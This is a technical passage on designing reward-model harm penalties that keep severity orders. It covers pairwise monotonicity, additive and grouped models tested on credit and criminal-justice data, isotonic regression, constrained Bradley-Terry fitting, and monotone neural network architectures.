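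Gupta and colleagues observed that the strong condition is restrictive. An additive model that satisfies it cannot learn anything like a logarithm for both features, because a logarithm is steep at the start and shallow later. They offer a looser alternative, range dominance, which requires that moving the more important feature from its lowest to its highest value change the output at least as much as doing the same with the other feature. Range dominance would not help here because the faulty penalty satisfies it, with the original severe curve spanning 2.7 and the mild one 1.6.

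### When the severe effect flattens out

The repaired curve works because its steps never fall below 1. Chen and Ye prove that an additive model can't be usefully repaired if the severe curve flattens completely.

Their proposition concerns a smooth additive penalty that never falls in either feature and satisfies the strong condition. If the slope of the severe curve is zero at even one point $s^*$, the mild curve is constant. The proof takes one line. In an additive model the strong condition means $p_s'(s) \ge p_m'(m)$ for every $s$ and $m$, and monotonicity means $p_m'(m) \ge 0$, so

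$$0 = p_s'(s^*) \;\ge\; p_m'(m) \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } m$$

The mild slope is therefore zero everywhere, and mild harm has no effect on the reward.

Chen and Ye apply this to features with a diminishing marginal effect, which they define as a slope that stays positive, keeps falling and tends to zero. The proposition as stated doesn't cover such a curve, because its slope never reaches zero. The same inequality still covers it, because the severe slope drops below any positive number as $s$ grows, and the mild slope has to stay below it everywhere.

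The requirement is weaker when the range of counts is limited. If the first mild element adds 1 to the penalty and the model counts up to $N$ severe elements, the severe penalty must reach at least $N$. An additive model can meet this requirement if its designer accepts a severe penalty that keeps rising at this rate. The penalty $m + 5s$ meets it, so the strong order with constant steps doesn't require a more complicated model.

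Human comparisons may not support constant steps, however. An annotator who has rejected a response for three severe elements can hardly reject it more firmly for a fourth, so a fitted severe curve will probably flatten. A builder who wants to keep that shape, the strong order and a real penalty for mild harm needs a joint function of the two counts, for example

$$P(m,s) = \min(m + 2s,\ 5)$$

The penalty is 2 for one severe element, 3 for one of each and 4 for two severe elements. Replacing a mild element with a severe one raises $m + 2s$ by 1, so the penalty can never fall. The proposition does not apply to this function because once a further severe element adds nothing to the penalty, a further mild one adds nothing either. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) uses a capped weighted sum of this kind for late payments. A smooth increasing function of $m + 2s$ would also work, and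 lattices, which are interpolated look-up tables, allow more general shapes.

When a harm penalty flattens, further harm doesn't lower the reward once a response has reached the cap, so training no longer discourages the policy from adding more. Whether the severe penalty should flatten is therefore the designer's decision, even when the data support flattening.

The data may also fail to show that an interaction is needed. Chen and Ye construct an example with two lengths of late payment, where the true probabilities of default are as follows.

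| | No shorter delay | One shorter delay | Two shorter delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No longer delay | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One longer delay | 0.30 | 0.35 | |
| Two longer delays | 0.40 | | |

If nobody in the data has one delay of each length, an additive model can fit all the other cells exactly. It then predicts $0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50$ for the missing cell, which is higher than the 0.40 for two longer delays. No accuracy test on the available data can detect the error. A common rule is to drop an interaction if the simpler model is about as accurate. Chen and Ye drop it only if both models also satisfy the required orders.

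Even when the data contain some examples of a rare combination, they can show the wrong order. In *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, Chen and Zhang (2023) simulated data sets of 10,000 samples in which the true curve was a logarithm, and so always rose, and checked whether the average outcome rose with the count from 0 to 4. When the counts had a mean of 0.6, the averages broke the order in 3.4% of the data sets. With a mean of 0.3, which makes high counts much rarer, they did so in 29.8%. Responses with several severe elements should also be rare in preference data, so a model without constraints could easily learn a reversed order for them.

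### Late payments and juvenile charges

Chen and Ye tested the conditions on three public data sets. In two of them the ordered features are counts, and in both the weak condition allowed the fault expected from the example above. On these two data sets they compared four models: an ordinary neural network, an unconstrained additive model made of small networks, an additive model with the weak condition, and a model with the strong condition that combines the related features in one function. Training adds a penalty for violations and increases it until the measured violations disappear.

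The credit data cover 120,969 borrowers, of whom about 7% defaulted. Three features count late payments of 30–59 days, 60–89 days and 90 days or more. The strong condition ranks longer delays above shorter ones. The following contributions raise the predicted risk of default, so they correspond to penalties.

| 30–59 days | 60–89 days | 90+ days | Additive, weak condition | Grouped, strong condition |
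|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Under the weak condition, a borrower with one delay of each length has a penalty of 3.9. If the shortest delay lasts another month, the penalty drops to 3.4, so the borrower gains by paying later. The last two rows contain a larger reversal, which Chen and Ye do not discuss. Two delays of over 90 days have a penalty of 2.2, and replacing one of them with a shorter delay raises the penalty to 3.1. Grouping the three features in a joint function removes both faults.

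The grouped model also gives a single delay of 30–59 days the same penalty as one of 60–89 days, 1.7 to one decimal place, whereas the additive model gave them penalties of 0.8 and 1.4. The strong condition allows ties, and the fit seems to have produced one here. Anyone who fits a reward this way should check that it still penalizes a single mild element less than a single severe one.

The second data set covers 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and comes from a public investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. Chen and Ye required felonies to weigh at least as much as misdemeanours. According to their appendix, the two features count juvenile charges, and they cut both off at three because higher counts were too rare. In each cell below, the first number comes from the additive model with the weak condition and the second from the grouped model with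 the strong condition.

| Misdemeanours | No felony | One felony | Two felonies | Three felonies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.33 / 0.35 | 0.37 / 0.54 | 0.37 / 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.54 / 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.20 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.56 |

The additive model gives 0.37 for two felonies and 0.50 for one felony and one misdemeanour, when two felonies should score higher. This happens because the felony curve rises by 0.33 for the first charge but only 0.04 for the second, while the first misdemeanour adds 0.17. The error was worse without any constraints, with three felonies at 0.37 and one charge of each kind at 0.65. The grouped model puts the two cases in the correct order, giving 0.54 for two felonies and 0.53 for one of each.

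In the grouped model, two misdemeanours add 0.49 to the log-odds of reoffending and one felony adds 0.35, so the strong condition did not produce lexical priority here either. Correcting one comparison also changed others that nobody had complained about. Two misdemeanours add only 0.19 in the additive model, and the increase from 0.19 to 0.49 multiplies the estimated odds of reoffending by about 1.35 for a defendant with two misdemeanours and no felony, if the rest of the prediction stays the same.

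Accuracy was nearly the same for all four models. ROC-AUC ranged from 0.795 to 0.802 on the credit data, with the grouped model highest, and from 0.717 to 0.719 on the criminal-justice data. Classification error ranged from 6.5% to 6.6% on the credit data and from 33.5% to 34.3% on the criminal-justice data. The grouped model had the highest error on the criminal-justice data, but its 0.8-point gap from the best model is about 14 of some 1,800 test cases, and each data set had a single random split. The strong order had little effect on accuracy in these two cases, so accuracy gives almost no basis for choosing between the two values for two misdemeanours.

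### Yes-or-no features and longer severity scales

Part of the difficulty disappears when each feature is a yes-or-no answer. The only comparison left is between a response with just the severe harm and a response with just the mild one, so the weak and strong conditions are the same. An additive model satisfies both if the weight on the severe harm is at least as large as the weight on the mild one. The same holds when graders report probabilities and the reward is linear in them, because the slopes are constant. If the builder passes the probabilities through curves that flatten out, the earlier problem returns.

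Chen and Ye's third data set, on 299 patients with heart failure, has features of this type. They required anaemia, high blood pressure and diabetes each to count for at least as much as smoking in predicting death. The unconstrained additive model had associated high blood pressure and diabetes with better survival, and the constraints removed this effect. The error fell from 18.9% to 17.6%, a difference of one person in a test set of about 75.

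Yes-or-no features don't record counts, so a response with one threat gets the same penalty as a response with five. That may be acceptable if the policy seldom produces more than one threat per response.

With three or more levels of severity, enforcing the strong condition between neighbouring levels is enough to guarantee it between all levels. If replacing a mild element with a moderate one never lowers the penalty, and neither does replacing a moderate one with a severe one, then replacing a mild element with a severe one never lowers it either, since this is equivalent to making both replacements in turn. In additive models, the weak condition between neighbouring levels also guarantees it between all levels, because it compares the steps of the curves at the same count.

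In a model with interactions, the weak condition can hold between mild and moderate harm and between moderate and severe harm, but fail between mild and severe harm. Suppose two responses contain two moderate elements each, and we add one mild element to the first and one severe element to the second. No sequence of permitted swaps leads from the first response to the second, so the model can still penalize the added mild element more than the severe one. The builder then has to impose the condition on mild and severe harm directly.

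Chen and Ye also warn against grouping only some of the levels. Suppose severe and moderate harm share a joint function $g(s,d)$, where $d$ is the number of moderate elements, and mild harm has a separate curve $p_m$. Even a weak condition between moderate and mild harm then requires

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial d}(s, y) \;\ge\; p_m'(y) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } y$$

If $g$ flattens when there are many severe elements, the left side approaches zero, so the mild curve must be flat too. Chen and Ye's rule is to put all features that appear in pairwise conditions into one joint function if any of those conditions is strong.

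### What counts as an equal amount

Unlike monotonicity in a single feature, pairwise conditions depend on the units used to count each harm. The penalty $m + 1.5s$ satisfies both pairwise conditions. If the grader instead counts mild elements in pairs, so that $m' = m/2$, the same penalty becomes $2m' + 1.5s$. Every response keeps its score, but the penalty now fails both conditions because one more unit of mild harm adds more to the penalty than one more unit of severe harm. Changing units can also hide a fault. The penalty $2m + 1.5s$ fails when the grader counts single elements, but counting severe elements in pairs, so that $s' = s/2$, turns it into $2m + 3s'$, which passes.

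Monotonicity in one feature still holds after any change of scale that keeps the values in order, such as taking a logarithm. Range dominance also holds after a change of units, but it depends on the lowest and highest values the builder allows. According to its documentation, the machine-learning library TensorFlow therefore requires both limits before its linear layers can apply range dominance.

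The weak condition starts from equal amounts, so it needs a common zero as well as a common unit. If one grader rates harm from 0 to 9 and another from 1 to 10, a rating of 4 means different things on the two scales, and shifting one scale changes which comparisons the swap test makes. A shift does not affect the strong condition, because it holds from every starting point.

*Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (Chen and Ye, 2022), which introduced the weak condition, requires the two features to lie in the same space. Its example is recent and older credit inquiries about a borrower. One recent inquiry should count for more than one older one. But Chen and Ye would not compare five recent inquiries with two recent and three older ones, because the effect of recent inquiries diminishes and the mixed pattern might itself indicate risk. Chen gives a similar case for admission to a science degree.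 When an applicant's maths and verbal scores are equal, a gain in maths should help more, but an applicant with a strong maths score and a very weak verbal score may gain more from improving the verbal score. A swap test suits both cases, and the strong condition would be wrong for them.

The unit for counting harmful elements depends on the grader's instructions. A threat that runs over three sentences could count as one element or three, and a grader that splits insults finely but reports dangerous advice as a single block is in effect using a smaller unit for mild harm. The instructions should therefore define an element the same way for both kinds of harm, perhaps as one distinct act that the response encourages or commits. A builder can count a sample in two reasonable ways and compare the resulting orders to see how much they depend on the counting method.

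The probabilities from the mild-harm and severe-harm graders are on a common scale only if both graders are calibrated, so that each is right six times in ten when it gives a probability of 0.6. If the grader reports only the worst level of harm in a response, there is only one feature, and an ordinary monotonicity constraint is enough.

### Whether the strong order is itself a moral judgement

Strong pairwise monotonicity implies that adding a severe element is always at least as bad as adding a mild one, however many of each the response already contains. Some people would reject this because a second method of poisoning the dog may add little for a reader who already has the first, whereas an insult does a new kind of harm. They could still accept the swap test without contradicting themselves.

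Chen and Ye treat ranking felonies above misdemeanours as a matter of justice and conclude that nobody should use a model that violates this order. Chen and Zhang support such an order because a more severe event is a stronger sign of future behaviour, and because a system that penalises a misdemeanour more than a felony could lead people to commit the felony. They would also rank recent events above older ones, even where the data suggest the opposite, because people should have a chance to improve.

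Only some of this applies to a reward model. A reward does not forecast a response's future conduct, and a response has no past conduct to forgive. The argument from incentives applies more directly, because training moves the policy towards whatever scores higher, whereas Chen and Ye had to assume that borrowers and offenders would learn how their scores work. If replacing an insult with dangerous advice raises the reward, training tends to push the policy towards doing so.

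The moral objection also has less force for rewards than for predictions. The probability that a defendant reoffends has a true value, and if people with one charge of each kind reoffend more often than people with two felonies, a constraint that reverses the two makes the forecast wrong. A reward reflects somebody's view of which responses are better, so it has no true value for a constraint to distort. Leaving out the constraint means accepting the annotators' view, along with however the model extrapolates to combinations they never saw. The faulty additive penalty ranked two severe elements as less bad than one of each, although nobody had chosen that order.

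The case for the strong condition is therefore best when the severe category is narrow and its elements are distinct harms, such as instructions for two different attacks. When the elements can repeat each other, a builder can count duplicates once or require only the swap test. Specialists disagree about which condition suits features ordered in time. Gupta and colleagues forecast weekly sales of 811 products and required recent weeks to dominate older ones in the strong sense, which lowered test error more than monotonicity alone did. Chen and Ye hold that only the weak condition is justified for recent and older late payments. Gupta and colleagues did not try the strong condition in their largest experiment, which predicted what users intend by a search query, because it would have forced the curve for each constrained feature into a straight line.

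## Fitting ordered scores to ratings and comparisons

After choosing the features and the orders, a builder must find the scores that most closely match human judgements while obeying those orders. The simplest case has one feature and ratings on a fixed scale.

### Pooling neighbouring levels

Isotonic regression is the best fit to data among all functions that respect a given order. Number the severity levels from 0 (harmless) to 4. Let $y_i$ be the mean rating at level $i$, $w_i$ the number of ratings there and $x_i$ the score to fit. With squared error, the problem is

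$$\min_x \sum_i w_i\,(y_i - x_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_0 \ge x_1 \ge \dots \ge x_4$$

Several statisticians arrived at the method independently in the 1950s, as de Leeuw, Hornik and Mair recount in *Isotone Optimization in R* (2009). The usual way to solve it is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm:

1. Treat each level as its own block, and use its mean rating as its score.
2. Wherever a block scores higher than the less severe block next to it, merge the two and give the merged block the weighted mean of its ratings.
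3. Repeat until the scores no longer rise anywhere.

| Severity level | Number of ratings | Mean rating | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.2 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.225 |

Level 2 has a higher mean than level 1, so the algorithm merges them and gives both the score $(30 \times 0.6 + 10 \times 0.7)/40 = 0.625$. Levels 3 and 4 are also in the wrong order, so it merges them and gives both $(15 \times 0.2 + 5 \times 0.3)/20 = 0.225$. The three remaining blocks are in order, so the algorithm stops. Sometimes one merge causes another. If the mean at level 0 were 0.61, the merged score of 0.625 would exceed it, and all three levels would end up at 0.6175.

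Giving neighbouring levels a common score when their means are in the wrong order produces an exact fit. Their fitted scores must be equal, because if they differed in the required order, moving them closer together would reduce the error. Under squared error, the best common score is the weighted mean. Yamasaki (2026) shows in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* that the same averages maximise the likelihood for yes-or-no ratings. Under absolute error, the best common score is a weighted median, which is less sensitive to a few extreme ratings.

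Software can either let two responses at the same level have different fitted values or require them to have the same value. The first option is more common, according to de Leeuw and colleagues, but a reward that depends only on the measured features needs the second.

Levels 1 and 2 have the same fitted score. A builder who wants a gap of at least 0.05 between neighbouring levels can add $0.05i$ to the mean for level $i$, run the algorithm, and subtract $0.05i$ from the result. The scores are then 0.9, 0.6375, 0.5875, 0.2375 and 0.1875. The gap within each merged block comes only from the builder's choice of 0.05 and is not evidence of a difference in the ratings.

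### Several features at once

When mild and severe elements are both counted, the combinations of counts form a grid, and a cell can have more than one neighbour that must score at least as high. De Leeuw and colleagues write such a partial order as a matrix inequality, $Ax \ge 0$, where $x$ is the vector of cell scores. Each row of $A$ has $+1$ for the cell that must score at least as high as another, $-1$ for that other cell, and zeros elsewhere. Minimising a squared error under linear inequalities is a quadratic programme, which standard software can solve.

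Only direct neighbours need a row, because the other orders follow from them. For zero to three elements of each kind, 24 rows enforce all 84 orders that monotonicity requires. Strong pairwise monotonicity fixes more orders but needs only 21 rows. It makes the separate rows for adding a severe element redundant, because that step is equivalent to adding a mild element and upgrading a mild one to severe, in either order.

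Here is a small case with at most one element of each kind.

| | Mean rating (number) | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.9 (40) | 0.9 |
| One mild | 0.6 (20) | 0.6 |
| One severe | 0.5 (10) | 0.533 |
| One of each | 0.7 (2) | 0.533 |

The last row should score no higher than the two above it. Merging it with "one severe" gives $(10 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.7)/12 = 0.533$, which is below 0.6, so "one mild" keeps its own mean. The two ratings of 0.7 have little influence because they are averaged with ten others.

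*Estimation and inference of domain means subject to shape constraints* (Oliva, Meyer and Opsomer, 2018) applies this kind of pooling to survey averages, such as salaries by job and city. In its simulations, the constrained averages were more accurate than the ordinary ones, especially for small groups, even when the assumed order held only approximately. Rare combinations of harm are also small groups, so they may benefit in the same way, but the study did not include ratings of language models.

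Pooling does not remove the need for data, which grows quickly with the number of features. Han, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Isotonic regression in general dimensions*, study functions of $d$ features that are monotone in each. With $n$ observations, the average squared error of the least-squares fit shrinks at the rate

$$n^{-\min\{2/(d+2),\;1/d\}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and no method has a better worst-case rate. The fit does better when the true function is flat on a small number of rectangular blocks. Ignoring the logarithmic factors, the rates imply the following increases in data.

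| Features | Data needed to halve the error | The same, for a function with few flat blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 times as much | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 | 64 times | 8 times |

A free table of scores is therefore realistic only for two or three features. A model with more features needs further structure, such as an additive form or a network or lattice designed to preserve order.

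### Fitting to comparisons

Preference data mostly consist of comparisons, so the fit has to use the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose each response belongs to one of three classes, A (mild harm), B (medium) and C (severe), and all responses in a class get the same score. Annotators compared responses that were alike apart from their class.

| Pair | Wins for the milder class | Wins for the more severe class |
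|---|---|---|
| A against B | 30 | 10 |
| A against C | 14 | 6 |
| B against C | 8 | 12 |

Write $\beta_i$ for the score of class $i$ and $w_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ beat $j$. The log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to these results, is

$$\ell(\beta) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \ln \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j)$$

*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) shows that this function is concave. A straight line between two points on its graph never lies above the graph, so the function has no local peaks besides the highest one.

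Only differences between scores matter, so we can set A's score to 0. The unconstrained maximum is then $\beta_B \approx -1.13$ and $\beta_C \approx -0.78$, which puts C, the severe class, 0.35 above B, the medium one. Both the direct and indirect comparisons support this order, since C beat B in 12 of 20, and A beat B 75% of the time but beat C only 70% of the time.

Now require $\beta_A \ge \beta_B \ge \beta_C$. The best fit ties B and C. Against the two together A won 44 of 60 comparisons, so its score is higher by

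$$\ln\frac{44}{16} \approx 1.01$$

A fit with B strictly above C cannot have a higher log-likelihood than the best fit with the two tied. A straight line from any such fit to the unconstrained maximum, where C is above B, passes through a point where the two are equal. Because the log-likelihood is concave and the line ends at its maximum, it cannot fall along the line, so the tied point is at least as good as the starting point. A constraint is binding if it holds with equality in this way and the fit would change without it.

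The difference between predicted and actual wins measures how strongly the data conflict with the constraint. The tied model predicts that B wins $40 \times \tfrac{16}{60} + 10 = 20.67$ of its comparisons, but B won 18. It predicts 15.33 wins for C, which also won 18. The difference of 2.67 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the log-likelihood would start to rise if C were allowed above B. For A, the predicted and actual wins are both 44. The constraint lowers the log-likelihood from −48.19 to −48.66.

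Fitting the scores without constraints and pooling them afterwards may not give the exact constrained fit. Weighting B and C by their numbers of comparisons, 60 and 40, puts them 0.99 below A, whereas the exact answer is 1.01. The difference is small here but may be larger in other cases. In *Rank Consistent Bradley-Terry Models for Repeated Tournaments*, Singh and Das (2014) use a version of this shortcut on results from college basketball, where experts rank 16 teams in each group before play begins. They pool the scores in several ways and keep the version with the highest likelihood, which may not be the exact constrained maximum.

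Such fits often give different ranks the same strength. In the men's tournaments, ninth-ranked teams beat eighth-ranked ones in 60 of 116 games. Singh and Das object to giving differently ranked teams equal strengths, so they also fit strengths that follow a smooth curve with one or two parameters. A reward can have a similar form, such as a penalty of $b$ for each severity level, but this assumes the shape of the curve.

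An order constraint does not limit how far a fitted strength can fall when results are lopsided. In the same data, no 16th-ranked team won a game, so the likelihood keeps rising as the strength of such a team falls. Singh and Das therefore set a floor of 0.001 for strengths, with the top team at 100. Similarly, if severe responses never win a comparison, their fitted penalty grows until a limit or a loss term that discourages large scores stops it. The order is then right, but the builder's choice of limit or loss term determines the size of the penalty.

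### Linear rewards with constrained weights

Few data sets have enough comparisons for each combination of features, so builders usually fit weights. Take again the reward $ah - bm - cs$. Write $\Delta h$, $\Delta m$ and $\Delta s$ for the values of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The loss for one pair is

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(a\,\Delta h - b\,\Delta m - c\,\Delta s)}\right)$$

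A Bradley-Terry model whose strengths are linear in explanatory variables is a logistic regression on differences in those variables. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) documents a software package for such models. In SMORM, a reward model by Zhang and colleagues, the features are instead the final hidden state of a language model. One linear layer is trained on comparisons and a second on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. Neither layer has order constraints.

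With measured features, monotonicity requires $a, b, c \ge 0$, and a builder who also wants the strong order between the two harms adds $c \ge b$. The problem stays convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The function $\ln(1+e^{-z})$ is convex in $z$, and $z$ is linear in the weights. The constraints are linear inequalities, so any weighted average of two sets of weights that satisfy them also satisfies them.

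A change of features turns the order constraint into a sign constraint. Put $c = b + e$ with $e \ge 0$. The penalty becomes

$$bm + cs = b(m+s) + es$$

so it is enough to use the total number of elements and the number of severe ones as features, each with a nonnegative weight. Any logistic regression software that accepts lower bounds on weights can fit this. Writing a weight as $e^u$ also keeps it positive, but the loss may no longer be convex in $u$, and no finite $u$ gives a weight of exactly zero.

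The penalty can be nonlinear in the number of severe elements. If $d_k$ is the extra penalty for the $k$-th severe element, the reward is linear in the yes-or-no features "at least one severe element", "at least two" and so on. Requiring every $d_k \ge 0$ allows any curve in which the penalty never decreases as severe elements are added. With three steps of each kind, the strong order adds nine linear inequalities, one for each pair of a severe and a mild step.

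Constraints should be applied while the weights are being fitted. Suppose annotators compare a plain response with one that is more helpful by 1 point but contains a severe element, and prefer the second in 80 of 100 cases. In 20 other pairs the responses are equally helpful, and the one with the severe element wins 12. The unconstrained weights solve $a - c = \ln 4$ and $-c = \ln 1.5$, so $a = 0.98$ and $c = -0.41$, which gives severe harm a bonus. Changing $c$ to 0 without refitting gives a model that predicts 73% for the first kind of pair. Refitting under $c \ge 0$ also gives $c = 0$ but raises $a$ to 1.39, which restores the observed 80%. The sign constraint prevents a bonus for severe harm, but the model still has no penalty for it. Getting a penalty requires setting a positive minimum for $c$ or collecting better comparisons.

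### Why recalibration cannot repair an inversion

Isotonic regression is also a popular way to adjust the scores of language-model judges, which are models that rate the outputs of other models. It fits an increasing function $g$ that maps a judge's scores to human ratings. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) fits a separate function for each judge on each data set, because some judges consistently score higher or lower than human annotators. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) fits such a function to 330 scores from a panel of medical experts. After calibration, the judges' average score matched the panel's. The calibration raised the scores while the maximum stayed at 5, so their range narrowed.

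These methods deliberately preserve the order of the scores. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) aims to make scores comparable between judges without lowering their correlation with human judgements. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) uses an increasing map that matches quantiles, so a judge's median score, for example, maps to the human median.

If a reward model gives 2 to a harmless response and 3 to the same response with a severely harmful element added, no nondecreasing function $g$ of the reward can put the harmless response ahead, because $g(3) \ge g(2)$. At best, $g$ can tie the two by being flat between 2 and 3, but it then ties all other responses with scores in that range, including pairs the model had ordered correctly. Correcting the order requires a function that takes severity $s$ as a separate input. One can fit $g(r,s)$, increasing in the old reward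 $r$ and decreasing in $s$, to new human ratings. The harmless response can then score higher, but this isn't guaranteed because the harmful one still has the higher $r$.

Yamasaki's "isotonic Bradley–Terry model" uses isotonic regression to replace the logistic function $\sigma$ with an increasing curve fitted to the data, and is applied to football, baseball and tennis results. The name can mislead a builder, because the model doesn't constrain the order of the players' strengths, so a severe class could still score above a mild one. Refitting the strengths under the new curve is also, in general, no longer a convex problem.

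### Features of the prompt alone

Suppose a builder adds a feature $q$ that equals 1 when the prompt is about weapons, and gives it the weight $v$. Both responses in a comparison have the same prompt, so the term $vq$ appears in both rewards and cancels in their difference. Changing $v$ therefore does not change the loss. Fitting software will leave $v$ at its starting value, shrink it to zero if the loss penalizes large weights, or report an error. The resulting value is not evidence about prompts on weapons, and a sign constraint on $v$ does not affect how the model ranks responses to the same prompt.

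Even without prompt features, comparisons determine Bradley–Terry scores only up to a constant. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains that statisticians choose this constant by convention, usually by fixing the score of one item or the sum of all scores.

A prompt feature affects comparisons when it changes the weight of a response feature. In the penalty $(c + dq)s$, the term $dqs$ differs between two responses with different numbers of severe elements, so the data can determine $d$. Monotonicity for both kinds of prompt requires two linear inequalities, $c \ge 0$ for $q = 0$ and $c + d \ge 0$ for $q = 1$.

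Ratings can reveal the effect of a prompt, but that effect can be mistaken for the effect of harm. Suppose raters give 0.8 to every response about gardening and 0.3 to every response about weapons, and severe elements occur only in the second group. Isotonic regression on the combined ratings shows a drop of 0.5 for severe harm, although no rater marked a response down for it. Fitting a separate baseline for each prompt avoids this error, but in this example it would leave no information about severity, so the builder would have to collect responses to the same prompt with and without a severe element.

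### When a constraint binds

A constraint changes the fit only when human judgements disagree with the required order. The disagreement may come from noise, biased raters, an unmeasured difference between the responses, or a mistake in the constraint.

Noise is the easiest explanation to check. In the example with three classes, twice the drop in log-likelihood is 0.93. If B and C were truly equal, a drop at least that large would occur in about 17% of samples, so the reversal could easily be chance. With ten times as many comparisons in the same proportions, that share would be about 0.1%. The multiplier is a poor substitute for this test because it grows with the amount of data, from 2.67 to 26.7 in the same example. In the table of severity ratings, the reversal between levels 1 and 2 is only 0.6 standard errors if each rating was a yes or a no.

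More data from the same source won't remove the other causes. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025), models predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Clinicians expect survival to fall, or at least not rise, with cancer stage, all else equal. A neural network and a set of boosted trees both broke this order, and their curves had different shapes despite the same training data. Vallon and colleagues name biased patient selection and noise as possible causes, and add that many models with different behaviour can be equally accurate on held-out data. A reversal that appears in one kind of model but not another is therefore weak evidence against a constraint.

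When a reward model shows a reversal, matched pairs help find the cause. An editor adds one severe element to a response and changes nothing else, and annotators compare the two versions. If the reversal disappears, the harmful responses in the original data were probably better in some way the features didn't measure.

| Cause of the reversal | More comparisons of the same kind | Matched pairs, same raters | Matched pairs, new raters |
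|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Usually fades | Usually fades | Usually fades |
| Unmeasured quality | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
| Bias of particular raters | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| Wrong constraint | Remains | Remains | Remains |

The last two rows are harder to separate than they look in the table, because new raters may share the bias of the old ones. Someone then has to inspect the pairs and decide whether the required order is right. For a rule such as "never reward added harm", a builder who agrees with Wang and Gupta will keep the constraint whatever the raters prefer. An order between two related categories of harm deserves less confidence, and persistent disagreement is a good reason to relax it.

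Reviewers should start with the responses that the constrained and unconstrained models score most differently. Vallon and colleagues showed clinicians how the two kinds of model made predictions for individual patients, and the clinicians could tell the models apart more clearly when their predictions differed more.

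## Flexible models that keep the order

A linear reward subtracts the same amount for every severe element, and a free table of scores needs too much data once there are more than two or three features. Several kinds of model lie between these two. Builders can restrict the signs of a neural network's weights, fit a look-up table under inequalities, add up small networks that each take one feature, or train an ordinary network with an extra loss that penalizes slopes in the wrong direction. Researchers developed and tested all four methods on data such as credit and court records, not on language-model rewards.

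### Networks with non-negative weights

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function called the activation. Suppose the network computes the penalty $P(m,s)$. If every weight is zero or positive and the activation never decreases, then raising a harm count cannot lower the output of any unit in the first layer. The same is then true of each later layer, so the penalty cannot fall. This holds for all inputs, including those unlike the training data.

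Features without a required order can stay free. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025), a physics paper that uses such a network, gives the rule for the first layer. Each raw weight $w$ becomes

$$w' = \begin{cases} |w| & \text{if the output should rise with the input} \\ -|w| & \text{if it should fall} \\ w & \text{if the input is free} \end{cases}$$

All later layers use $|w|$. Training adjusts the raw weights, which can have any sign, so standard optimisers work.

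The difficulty is the choice of activation. The most common one, the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, is convex because its slope rises from 0 to 1 as $z$ increases. Sartor and colleagues show that non-negative weights preserve convexity through any number of layers. In a convex penalty, each further element adds at least as much as the one before, so the marginal effect cannot diminish. Take the severe penalties 0, 2, 3 and 4 from the repaired curve in the earlier example. The closest convex curve, by squared error, is a straight line with slope 1.3, so the first severe element adds 1.3 to the penalty instead of 2. More data or more layers will not help. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) notes that the approximation can be arbitrarily poor for some non-convex functions.

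The result changes if the network computes the reward instead of the penalty. The weights on $s$ are then negative in the first layer, and

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(4-s) - 5$$

gives exactly 0, −2, −3 and −4. But this reward must be convex in helpfulness too, so an increase in $h$ from 8 to 9 has to add at least as much as an increase from 2 to 3. It also can't express a severe penalty that grows faster with each element. With ReLU units alone, the builder fixes the direction in which every ordered curve bends before seeing any data.

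### Activations that can bend both ways

One remedy is the min-max network mentioned earlier, which combines linear functions. The capped penalty $\min(m+2s,\,5)$ is a simple case. However, Liu, Han and colleagues report in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) that these networks perform poorly in practice. This is likely because only one linear function determines the output for each input, so each training example adjusts only that function.

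Another remedy is an S-shaped activation such as the logistic function. Four layers can approximate any monotone function if the activation is a sharp step, and a steep logistic function is close to a step. However, an S-shaped curve is almost flat at both ends, and poor starting values can put every unit on a flat part, where training barely changes the weights. The output is also bounded, so a penalty built this way eventually levels off.

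Runje and Shankaranarayana proposed a mixture of activation functions in 2023. As *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains, they start from one convex activation $\rho$ and derive others from it, including its point reflection $-\rho(-z)$. For ReLU, the reflection is $\min(0,z)$, which rises and then stays flat. For example, $\min(0,\,s-2)+2$ equals 0, 1, 2, 2 as $s$ goes from 0 to 3. Their design also includes a bounded activation, and the builder has to decide in advance how many units use each type.

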